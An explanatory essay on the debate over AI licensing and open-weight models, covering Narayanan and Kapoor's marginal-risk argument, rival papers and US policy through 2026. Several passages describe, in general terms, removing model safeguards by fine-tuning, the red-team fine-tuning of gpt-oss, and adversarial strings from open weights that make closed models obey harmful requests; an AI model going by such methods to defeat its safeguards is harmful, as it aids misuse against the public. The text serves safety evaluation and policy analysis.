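# Narayanan and Kapoor on open foundation models, AI licensing and nonproliferation

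## The 2023 proposals to license AI developers, and the argument against them

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists at Princeton University who criticize policies meant to make AI safer by limiting who may build or obtain it. They publish much of their argument in a newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, which in 2023 was called *AI Snake Oil*. They oppose licensing, which would allow only developers with government approval to build or release certain AI models, and restrictions on open models, whose weights anyone can download. They treat both as forms of nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy that here means reducing misuse by limiting who can get capable models.

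### Foundation models and their release

The dispute concerns foundation models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Developers train these large AI models on broad data, and other people can adapt them to many tasks. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Training is expensive but running the finished model is cheap, so anyone who has the weights can use the model without bearing most of its cost. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and usually gives users access through an app or a paid interface, which lets it refuse requests, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. The weights of an open foundation model, or open-weight model, are widely available, whether or not its data and code are. Anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

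People often alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small amount of data. Fine-tuning can add skills, and it can remove the developer's safeguards. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example of how fast this can happen. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights researchers could apply for, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT. Their version fell short of OpenAI's larger model, and they took it offline over cost and safety concerns, but the instructions for recreating it stayed public.

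### Calls for a pause and for licences

In March 2023 more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. They asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signatories wanted the pause to be "verifiable", but Fortune (2023) noted that they did not explain how anyone would verify it.

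On 16 May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away, as Fox News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. He also wanted tests before release, and thought the United States should act first but an effective system had to be global, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside him, asked for an agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Microsoft also backed licences for large models and for the data centres that host them.

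In September, three months after Narayanan and Kapoor had published their objections, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley put forward a more detailed plan. Under their outline for a US AI act, an independent body would license "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition (DailyAI, *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models*, 2023). According to *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article from a largely Stanford group, a company applying for a licence would have to register information about its model, run programmes for risk management, data governance, testing and incident reporting, and submit to audits.

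### The enforcement problem

Narayanan and Kapoor argued against licensing in a newsletter post on 10 June 2023, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. People who mean harm can train a model without a licence, they argued, so regulators would need a way to detect unlicensed training. Because training takes a great deal of computing, one suggestion was to have data centres report any customer who uses more than a set amount. But hardware gets cheaper and training methods get more efficient, so the computing needed for a given capability keeps shrinking, and regulators would have to watch smaller and smaller customers in more and more countries. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to require "increasingly draconian surveillance measures" and unprecedented international cooperation. They added that the know-how was already widespread, since several organisations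 had shared their entire code and training methods.

They also considered the narrower version that OpenAI favoured, which would require licences only for models above a compute threshold (a set amount of training computation). They allowed that this might be more feasible, but argued that it would still need extraordinary government powers unless every capable actor complied voluntarily. At most, they wrote, it would "buy a few years of time" before too many people could afford the training for anyone to police them.

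A reader who commented on the post at AI as Normal Technology doubted that such surveillance would be so unusual. The reader pointed out that governments already cooperate on drugs and hazardous materials, and routinely monitor financial transactions of $10,000, a hundredth of the price of a million-dollar training run. This is a good argument for rented computing in cooperating countries, but a weaker one for chips that a developer owns or data centres in a country that declines to take part.

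For the cost of training, Narayanan and Kapoor offered a worked example. Falcon was then one of the most capable open language models. Its developers had trained it on 384 Nvidia A100 GPUs, the specialised chips on which most AI training runs, for 60 days:

384 GPUs × 60 days × 24 hours = 552,960 GPU-hours

Amazon's cloud service rented out such a GPU for between $1.44 and $4.10 an hour, so the run would cost about $0.8 million at the low price and $2.3 million at the high one. Narayanan and Kapoor put the cost at "less than USD 1 million", which requires an hourly price below about $1.81. They noted that bulk buyers generally pay less than the hourly rate, so the figure is plausible for a large customer, but it is near the bottom of their own range. It also covers only GPU rental for one successful run, not salaries, data or failed attempts. Their argument can still hold despite these problems,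 because a great many companies and any government could afford $2.3 million. The bigger weakness is that the estimate is for Falcon rather than GPT-4, which they themselves called expensive to train.

Narayanan and Kapoor extrapolated from Falcon to GPT-4 using the falling cost of training image-recognition models. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of reaching the same performance fell 44-fold, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. They assumed, but did not show, that language models would follow the same path. If they do, a model that costs $50 million today would cost $5 million in a little over four years and $1 million in about seven. So "a few years" is a reasonable guess at how long a fixed capability stays expensive.

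The cost of training the best models, by contrast, has risen. Anderljung and colleagues put the most advanced models of 2023 at tens of millions of dollars, at least several times the top of the Falcon range, and Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) described the computing cost of training at the frontier as increasing rapidly. Matching last year's best model can become cheaper even as beating it becomes more expensive. A licence required only for the most expensive training runs would therefore still apply to a few rich companies with conspicuous data centres. But it would not permanently keep a particular capability, such as help with making a pathogen, out of circulation, because the cost of reproducing that capability falls. Narayanan and Kapoor's enforcement argument is therefore strong against permanent containment but much weaker against inspecting each new frontier model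 before others can copy it.

The post hardly discusses how much those few years are worth. Anderljung and colleagues compare holding back a dangerous model to security researchers keeping quiet about a software flaw until the company has had time to release a patch. On that view, a delay is valuable if somebody uses it to prepare, but if nobody does, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it achieves little.

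### The concentration problem

Their other objection would apply even to a licensing law that worked. A few companies already stood to profit most from generative AI, by building it into their apps, selling access to models or selling chips. If only licence holders could develop state-of-the-art models, there would be even fewer developers, and Narayanan and Kapoor named five risks that this would make worse.

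When thousands of apps run on one model, as many already did on GPT-3.5, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of them. Decisions also become uniform. A job applicant rejected by one company's screening tool may be rejected everywhere, because every employer has bought the same tool. The few remaining developers would decide what their chatbots may discuss, and so shape the limits of acceptable speech much as social media platforms do. Chatbots' opinions could sway the views of very large numbers of people. The fifth risk is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer the officials who oversee it. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the lobbying for licences as capture already under way, and predicted that licensed companies would dismiss critics as outsiders who lack expertise.

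The GPT-3.5 example weakens their argument, since thousands of apps had come to depend on one model without any licensing law. A licence makes this worse only by shutting out developers who would otherwise have competed, and if the threshold is high enough, the cost of training has already shut out most of them. The more serious threat to competition is that a licence might restrict open release. Anderljung and colleagues quote Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, who wanted government to be able to rule that models above a certain size and capability cannot be "freely shared around the world". Such a rule would prevent small companies that could never afford to train a frontier model from building on one that somebody else had released.

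The evidence for capture comes from other industries. Guha and colleagues cite research linking lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state requires licences for health occupations. They also cite an estimate that the median cost of bringing a new drug to market is $1.141 billion, a sum few newcomers can raise. These cases make the worry credible but don't show how large the effect would be for AI. Altman's interest in licences did not last. By May 2025 he was asking senators for regulation that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). If his company had expected a licence to protect it from rivals, he would probably have kept asking for one, though the political climate had also changed.

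Narayanan and Kapoor instead wanted a varied group of academics, companies and nonprofits to develop and evaluate state-of-the-art models. They cited decades of experience in information security, where dealing with flaws openly has worked better than hiding them. They conceded that open models also carry risks and need guardrails, but left discussion of those guardrails for later.

### Whether a rule can leak and stifle at once

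Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, noticed that people who call licensing unenforceable also tend to say it would stifle competition. He thought it very hard for both to be true, since a rule that can't be enforced wouldn't hold competitors back. He allowed for one exception, a rule that harms other developers but not enough to stop them. He also complained that market concentration and shared security flaws have nothing to do with why people fear extinction from AI.

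The exception is wider than he made it sound. A company with customers, investors and a registered address will obey a licensing law or leave the market, but a criminal group or a hostile government can ignore it. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, describes a rule of this kind in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). Licences to use the radio spectrum enriched the companies that held them and kept competitors out, while unlicensed "pirate" stations broadcast with cheap equipment. One that his agency shut down was a laptop connected to an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Employers buy their hiring software legally, so four of the five harms that Narayanan and Kapoor list could arise in the legal market however many people evade the law outside it. The fifth, capture, requires only that a licence exist.

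Wheeler's example also supports the case for licensing. The pirate stations could reach a neighbourhood and interfere with licensed stations, but they had far less power, and inspectors with direction-finding vehicles kept closing them down. If only the most powerful AI models are dangerous, a licensing law can miss the small ones and still achieve most of its purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor's two claims are therefore consistent, but each weakens the other. The more easily ordinary developers can evade the rule, the less it concentrates the market, and if it does confine frontier training to a few firms, it must be working against some developers.

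### The case for licensing frontier models

*Frontier AI Regulation* appeared in July 2023, a month after the newsletter post. Its 24 authors included academics, staff of policy institutes, and researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, whose involvement is relevant to concerns about regulatory capture. They defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Such capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks. The models then in use did not seem to them to qualify, but they thought regulators should assume that the next generation might. They suggested using very large training runs, of perhaps 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, as an initial test for which models to examine.

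They give three reasons why ordinary regulation would come too late. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, sometimes after release, when users find new ways of prompting a model or connect it to other tools. Safeguards on a released model are unreliable, because people keep finding ways round them. Models also spread, because developers publish them, thieves may steal them, and competitors commonly reproduce new results within one or two years. Regulators impose fines after the harm, but licensing lets them ask for evidence first, as they do with aircraft, power stations and medicines.

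Anderljung and colleagues distinguish a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. They see a reason to require a development licence as well, since someone could steal a model before its release, and a company might use it internally without ever releasing it. In the United States, experimental aircraft already need a special certificate before testing, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections. A development licence for AI could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run, and subsidies could help smaller firms comply.

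The proposal is more cautious than its critics sometimes suggest. Anderljung and colleagues would license only the highest-risk activities, and only where other kinds of regulation look inadequate. They thought that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and they list centralised power and regulatory capture among the scheme's dangers. They also concede that the scheme depends partly on training staying expensive. If millions of actors could build a frontier model, they write, it might make more sense to regulate use and protect society against dangerous uses than to try to stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor had already reached a similar conclusion. The two sides differ mainly over how soon training will be cheap enough for that many actors, and over what a regulator could accomplish in the meantime.

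### The comparison with drug approval

Guha and colleagues are sceptical of licensing on both of the grounds that Narayanan and Kapoor raised. They argue that developers could easily evade it, particularly abroad, and point to export controls, where governments have concentrated on hardware because software is hard to track. A compute threshold would miss smaller models that catch up with larger ones. Licences would also favour companies large enough to bear the cost. Rishi Bommasani, one of Guha's co-authors, has also worked with Narayanan and Kapoor on open models, so the agreement is not wholly independent.

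They add a difficulty that the newsletter post left out. A licensing office needs a standard to test against, and a good standard reflects how people will use the product, as crash tests imitate real crashes. A foundation model has no particular use, so it is hard to know what a realistic test would be. Developers also update their models often, and somebody would have to decide how large a change requires a new licence.

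Yet the United States already licenses some AI. By August 2024 the FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use it, the first in 1995. The agency has also begun to let manufacturers describe future updates in advance so that one approval covers them. Guha and colleagues think this experience is useful for regulators, but they doubt that the same procedures and timetables would suit a frontier model.

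Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison more closely. They call the FDA's method approval regulation, in which the regulator makes a company run tests and uses the results to decide whether the product may go ahead. This works for drugs because a molecule is well defined and stays the same from one patient to the next, the companies are known, and it is difficult to hide a clinical trial or the sale of a new medicine. Another reason is that doctors have studied harms such as liver damage for decades and can estimate how likely they are.

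Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. Fine-tuning can change a model's risks after approval, so it is unclear what the regulator has approved. Nobody has an established way to measure the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Even the FDA struggles to make companies finish the post-approval studies they promise. Companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 such commitments five years after the FDA approved the drugs in 2008. Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing testing and development rules and the lack of accepted indicators of catastrophic risk.

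Carpenter and Ezell are less pessimistic about enforcement than Narayanan and Kapoor. Very large training runs may be visible to the companies that supply the computing, and high costs may leave only a few developers to watch. They say explicitly that their argument is not an "impossibility result". Drug regulation took most of a century to develop. The federal law of 1906 gave officials no power to block a new drug, review before sale began in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness became compulsory only in 1962. Regulators could use lighter rules for AI, such as the reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 executive order, to learn what a later approval system would need. Carpenter and Ezell see one serious flaw in this gradual approach. It assumes that society can recover from its early mistakes, which may not be possible with the most severe risks.

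## The 2024 paper on open foundation models and its test of marginal risk

In their 2023 post on licensing, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that open models carry risks but put off discussing them. They returned to the subject in February 2024, with 23 co-authors, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). They argued that people disagreed about open models partly because they were measuring different things. They proposed measuring marginal risk, the risk that an open model adds beyond what closed models and existing technology such as web search already pose. In July they published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, a type of paper that makes a case for a view and need not report an experiment.

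Just over half of the 25 authors are academics. Others work at Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face and Mozilla, companies with a stake in open software or open models. Readers who are skeptical of *Frontier AI Regulation* because some of its authors work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have as much reason to be skeptical of this paper.

In a newsletter post about their paper, Kapoor and colleagues called a biosecurity study from MIT "a cautionary tale". In October 2023, Gopal and others had reported what a malicious user could learn from an open language model about obtaining a pandemic pathogen, and advised policymakers to avoid the spread of model weights. They did not check how much the same user could have learned from the web. RAND and OpenAI then ran studies with that comparison, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with only the internet. These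 results support the criticism of the MIT study's method, but they do not show that the difference was zero, and they cover only models available by early 2024.

### Properties and benefits of open models

Kapoor and colleagues list five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones:

- More people can obtain them, though running one still takes some skill and hardware.
- Users can customise them more deeply.
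- Users can adapt and run them on their own machines, so a hospital need not send patient records to a developer.
- The developer cannot take the weights back.
- The developer does not normally see how people use the model, and so cannot monitor or moderate that use.

The benefits come from the first three properties, and most of the worry comes from the last two. Many developers, not just the original one, decide how a model may behave. Companies can also build new products using private data, although open developers lack the records of user conversations that help closed developers improve their models. Scientists can repeat an experiment on a model that no company can retire, but they also need the training data to trace a bias to its source. Outsiders can examine the weights, but they can learn little from the weights alone about where the data came from, who worked on it or what the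 model does once people use it.

The fifth benefit is reduced concentration, which Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier raised as a problem with licences. A small company that downloads Meta's Llama 2 models avoids a training cost of about $6 million (3.3 million GPU-hours at $1.80 an hour), and its customised version may not share every flaw of its competitors' products. However, open weights do not reduce the market power of the few companies that sell chips and computing. Kapoor and colleagues also admit that the size of the economic benefits is "largely undocumented". The evidence for the benefits is therefore thin too, though they score only the studies of risk.

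### The six steps

The test adapts threat modelling, a computer security method in which analysts spell out who might attack, how, and what might stop them. The test has six steps, and the table shows how the MIT study scored on each.

| Step | What the analyst should establish | Score of the MIT study |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how | Full. It names untrained individuals who seek pandemic pathogens |
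| Existing risk | How serious the threat is without open models | Absent. It does not consider how such a person would proceed without them |
| Existing defences | What already protects society, and how well | Partial. It mentions scarce expertise and immunity, but not controls on buying materials |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add to the web and to closed models | Absent. It makes no comparison with the web or with closed models whose safeguards fail |
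| Ease of defence | How readily society could counter the added risk | Absent. It proposes liability and insurance without evidence that they would work |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the analysis takes for granted | Absent. It does not examine how future capabilities might change the result |

Kapoor and colleagues scored one study for each of seven misuse vectors, from phishing to disinformation, and found six incomplete. They stress that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but doesn't by itself show that open models increase the risk. They had not required the studies to try to measure that increase, and one dated from 2019, so the scores reflect the state of the evidence better than the quality of the individual studies. The one complete study, by Thiel and others on computer-generated images of child sexual abuse, found an added risk. Such images were still rare on the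 forums it covered, but most came from the open Stable Diffusion models.

A newsletter reader asked why Julian Hazell's phishing study had received no credit for evidence of marginal risk, when it showed that language models could write personalised scam emails at scale. Kapoor replied that Hazell had not shown that the emails would get past spam filters and other defences, or that open models posed a greater phishing risk than closed ones. A co-author added that no model could reliably refuse to write such emails, because the harm lies in a link or attachment that the model is never given. The reader pointed out that a company running a closed service can look at a customer's whole history and compare it with other customers'. Kapoor and his co-author are right about a single message, but a closed developer has some chance of noticing a campaign of thousands, and the developer of an open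 model has none.

### Two worked examples

Kapoor and colleagues applied all six steps to two misuse vectors. The first was the automated discovery of software flaws by hackers, small groups or states. Attackers already had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails. They also had a built-in advantage, because they need only one usable flaw while defenders have to guard against all of them. Defenders layer their protections, search their own software with the same tools, and pay outsiders to report bugs.

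The authors knew of no case in which someone had successfully used an open model for this kind of attack. Closed models did not look much safer. ChatGPT and the open Llama 2 both found the flaw when given the same faulty code. A company monitoring its customers also cannot easily tell a criminal looking for flaws from an engineer who wants to fix them. Language models could also help defenders, who have better access to their own systems. The authors therefore judged the marginal risk low, provided that defenders kept better access to the best tools and invested in them, and that rising capabilities did not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

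The paper uses uneven standards of evidence for attackers and defenders. For attackers it looks for successful misuse, but for defenders it also accepts a research demonstration. This probably mattered little with the models of early 2024. It would matter a great deal with a much more capable model, because nobody has misused a model yet on the day it is released.

The second example was fake intimate images of real people. Photoshop had long made these possible, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older software to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image models made the problem worse because someone can fine-tune one to depict a particular person, and people with no editing skill can then use that version. Developers of closed models can block such requests, but users of open models can easily get round such blocks. There were already documented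 victims. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and good defences hard to find.

They still did not recommend restricting image models in general. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so the authors thought nonproliferation was generally infeasible and favoured defences that limit distribution. Websites can take down models tailored for this abuse, and social media platforms can remove the images, although anonymous and encrypted channels limit what either can achieve. This approach makes sense for models that people already have, but it doesn't settle whether a developer should release the next one. It also illustrates the critics' main complaint, since nobody can recall the models that caused the harm.

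The authors acknowledge that their test is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It does not provide a way to weigh added risk against benefits, or to count what society loses when a model stays closed. It covers only known kinds of harm. A footnote excludes "speculative AI takeover scenarios", so the paper does not answer Zvi Mowshowitz's complaint that critics of licensing ignore the reasons people fear extinction.

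### The case against releasing the most capable models

The main opposing analysis was *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues. They agreed that open release had brought net benefits so far, but argued that the risks of some models likely to appear soon could outweigh the benefits, and that developers should not release the weights of such models, "at least not initially". Many of them worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and they included Hazell and Markus Anderljung, lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*.

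Seger and colleagues ask whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. They first consider whether an attacker could get the same knowledge anyway, a question much like the one behind marginal risk. They then ask how well each side can use the knowledge, how many people would work on a solution, whether a good solution exists and how easily it would spread. The answers favour defenders in ordinary software, where a patch usually removes the flaw and automatic updates deliver it. Fixes for AI models tend to be partial, because nobody fully understands how the models work, and a user who wants a forbidden capability can keep the old copy. Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that openness favours attackers more in AI than in software.

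This weakens the analogy with information security that Narayanan and Kapoor had used in 2023. Publishing a program helps defenders fix the software under attack, but a dangerous model is the attacker's tool, and fixing one copy leaves the others dangerous. The 2024 paper favors hardening the targets, which partly answers this objection and works best where defenders can update those targets quickly.

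Both sides of the debate over open models cite an experiment in which researchers used the weights of open models to construct strings of characters that made closed models, including GPT-4, obey harmful requests. Kapoor and colleagues list it among the research that open models make possible, while Seger and colleagues cite it to show that releasing one model can expose the weaknesses of others. A test that only compares what an open model and a closed model can do would miss this effect on other models.

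Keeping a model's weights private doesn't fully protect its safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that researchers have removed safeguards by fine-tuning the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as Llama 2. A company that sells fine-tuning can at least inspect the training data. Seger and colleagues wanted developers to try intermediate arrangements before publishing weights, such as releasing a model in stages through a paid interface or giving selected researchers and auditors deeper access.

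### The burden of proof

The two groups assign the burden of proof differently. Kapoor and colleagues ask researchers to demonstrate an added risk, and want policymakers to consider further measures if that risk is large enough. Seger and colleagues ask the developer to assess the model rigorously before release, including what others could do by fine-tuning it. A model that nobody has studied could therefore be released under the first approach but not under the second.

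A developer that wrongly withholds a model can publish it later, but it can't reverse a mistaken release. This favours caution where the possible harm is catastrophic. For phishing and other harms that society already manages, delay may well do more harm than release. Kapoor and colleagues warned that low marginal risk today does not rule out risks later.

Missing evidence also means little if nobody has looked for it. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed testing criteria, and most met none. In November, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

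### A rising baseline

If each new open model makes some attack 5% more likely to succeed than the best earlier model did, the likelihood doubles after fifteen releases, even though no single release looks alarming. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "a slippery slope" to judge open releases against previous ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one.

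The wording of the 2024 test avoids part of this problem. Its second and third steps cover risks and defences "absent open foundation models", so developers cannot use one open release to justify the next. But the test also allows comparison with closed models, which keep improving. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. Some companies' safety policies let them weaken their protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones, according to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which generally favours measuring marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, had warned that each company might behave recklessly because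 it expected its competitors to.

The newer baseline is still useful for some decisions, such as whether to release a model openly. Withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally capable open one is already available. A government that wants to know how much danger AI has added since 2023 needs the older baseline. A developer could report the risk measured against both.

### Testing before release

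OpenAI tried to gather evidence before it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since 2019, in August 2025. Developers had usually reported how often an open model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, objected that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can change. They therefore fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to make it as dangerous as they could.

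They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while largely preserving its abilities. They then trained it further on biology, giving it a web browser, and on hacking, using 264 practice challenges. They compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level, and with open models from Chinese developers.

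The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's open model with web browsing. It scored below o3 on the hacking challenges, and no model completed a simulated network attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

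The comparison has errors in both directions. The researchers did not fine-tune the competing open models, which exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. In biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker could get by defeating its safeguards. If real attackers find that difficult, the baseline is too high and the study understates the marginal risk. The tests were also mostly harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, and a determined attacker might build better tools around the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge much of this and advise developers to consider absolute risk too, in case a series of small increases adds up to a dangerous level.

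METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the fine-tuning method but not the merits of releasing the weights. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises OpenAI for relying on "a moving target" and its own internal standards, without outside oversight. METR's review addresses only a small part of this criticism, since OpenAI still made the decision. Even so, the study shows that a developer can learn a good deal before releasing weights, which cannot be undone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) now treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of assessing an open model's worst-case risk. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai delayed the weights of its GLM-5.3 model by two weeks for safety testing, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Two weeks is enough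 for automated tests but leaves very little time for anyone outside the company to act on the results.

### Measurements in 2026

The main assumption in the software example is that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured something close to this. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, AISI tested models on 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer attacks on simulated networks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the strongest open model tested, matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and just under seven months earlier on the main simulated network. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A long run on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, against $85 with the closed model it matched there.

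*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found that the model's hacking ability matched that of a closed model four months older. On a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, while two newer closed models scored 38% and 41%. Kimi K3, which replaced GLM-5.2 as the leading open model, scored 32% in a later test by CAISI.

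Defenders who use closed models therefore still have better tools, as the 2024 paper assumed, but their lead is only months long and helps only those who use it. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to draw out their full ability. But its simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there does not show that an attack would work against a well-protected company.

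Capability scores also don't reflect differences in safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack, and that it answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models did. CAISI left the model's safeguards in place for these tests, but anyone with the weights can remove them. An attacker may therefore get more help from a slightly weaker open model than from a stronger closed one. None of these tests measured how much harm people cause with open models, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the added risk compared with closed models as unclear.

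## How the argument was used in US policy, 2023 to 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about marginal risk entered US policy through a study of open models that President Biden commissioned in October 2023. The agency responsible for the study defined marginal risk almost exactly as they did and advised the government not to restrict open models yet. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Federal policy has continued to avoid licences, but the later decisions have no known link to Narayanan and Kapoor.

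### The executive order of October 2023

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. It applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, or if it would become dangerous only after easy modifications.

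Developers had to tell the government about current and planned training, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Until the Commerce Department settled on a better definition, this duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. At its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would reach the main threshold in under two weeks:

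10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days

Real training runs take longer because clusters don't sustain their theoretical maximum. Biden also told the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models of this size.

These were reporting duties, and companies did not need a licence to train or release a model. The order took no side on open weights. It acknowledged that they had substantial benefits and security risks, and gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and recommend a policy.

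A day later, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani wrote in *What the executive order means for openness in AI* that the order was good news on balance for people who favour openness. They welcomed its lack of licensing and liability rules and its emphasis on protecting likely targets. The order called for AI tools that find flaws in critical software and for better screening of people who buy synthetic DNA. Both measures can help whether an attacker uses an open model, a closed one or no model at all.

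They doubted that the compute threshold, or any other criterion fixed in advance, could "effectively anticipate the riskiness of individual models". Fine-tuning an open model is cheap and can greatly change its behaviour, but nobody would have to register the result. Developers might also design models to stay just below the threshold. Even so, the rule was not a "deal breaker" for them, because every open model then available fell well below 10²⁶ operations and the reports, taken together, could give officials a better picture of the risks. They worried more that the register might become a first step towards licences.

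Their objection is a strong argument against using computing power to decide which models are dangerous. It is a weaker argument against the order, which used computing power to decide which companies to question first and required officials to update the threshold regularly.

Narayanan and colleagues wrote that "sufficiently serious liability" would amount to a ban on releasing weights. The developer of an open model cannot control its users, so it can do little to limit what it might owe. The effect depends on the liability rule. A developer that had to pay for every harm anyone caused with its model would probably keep the weights private, but one that had to pay only if it had skipped reasonable tests could still publish them. Narayanan and colleagues do not distinguish between these cases, though they say in a note that liability would be much easier to justify for products built on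 AI than for the underlying models.

### The policy brief of December 2023

In December Narayanan and Kapoor released a policy brief with three Stanford research groups, drawing on a workshop they had held in September. In their summary for AI as Normal Technology, *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, they wrote that the evidence for several supposed risks, including those in biology and cybersecurity, was "overstated".

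They also acknowledged that people had already used open models to make vast amounts of fake intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. They proposed addressing this by acting against the places where people share the models and images. On CivitAI, a website for sharing image models, users had been able to offer rewards for the best model for making pornography of a particular real person.

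The brief opposed liability more strongly than the October post. It said that making open developers liable for downstream harms, or requiring them to ensure that generated content could be traced to its source, would lead to a "de facto ban". Its summary omitted the October qualification that the liability had to be serious enough. Narayanan and Kapoor supported investing in detecting early signs of future risks. Without evidence of such risks, they wanted policymakers to be cautious about rules that curbed the benefits of open models without reducing harm.

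### The NTIA consultation

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, conducted the study of open weights. It opened the consultation in the same week as the policy brief, at an event where one of the brief's authors spoke. According to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency published its questions in February 2024, the same month Kapoor and colleagues published their paper on marginal risk. It received 332 comments, held two public events and based its findings largely on this input.

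NTIA's *Background* chapter, which covers method, defines marginal risks and benefits as those that open weights add "compared to those that come from non-open foundation models or from other technologies". Bommasani and others had proposed nearly the same definition of marginal risk in their comment, using search engines as the example of an existing technology. NTIA's main change was to apply the comparison to benefits too.

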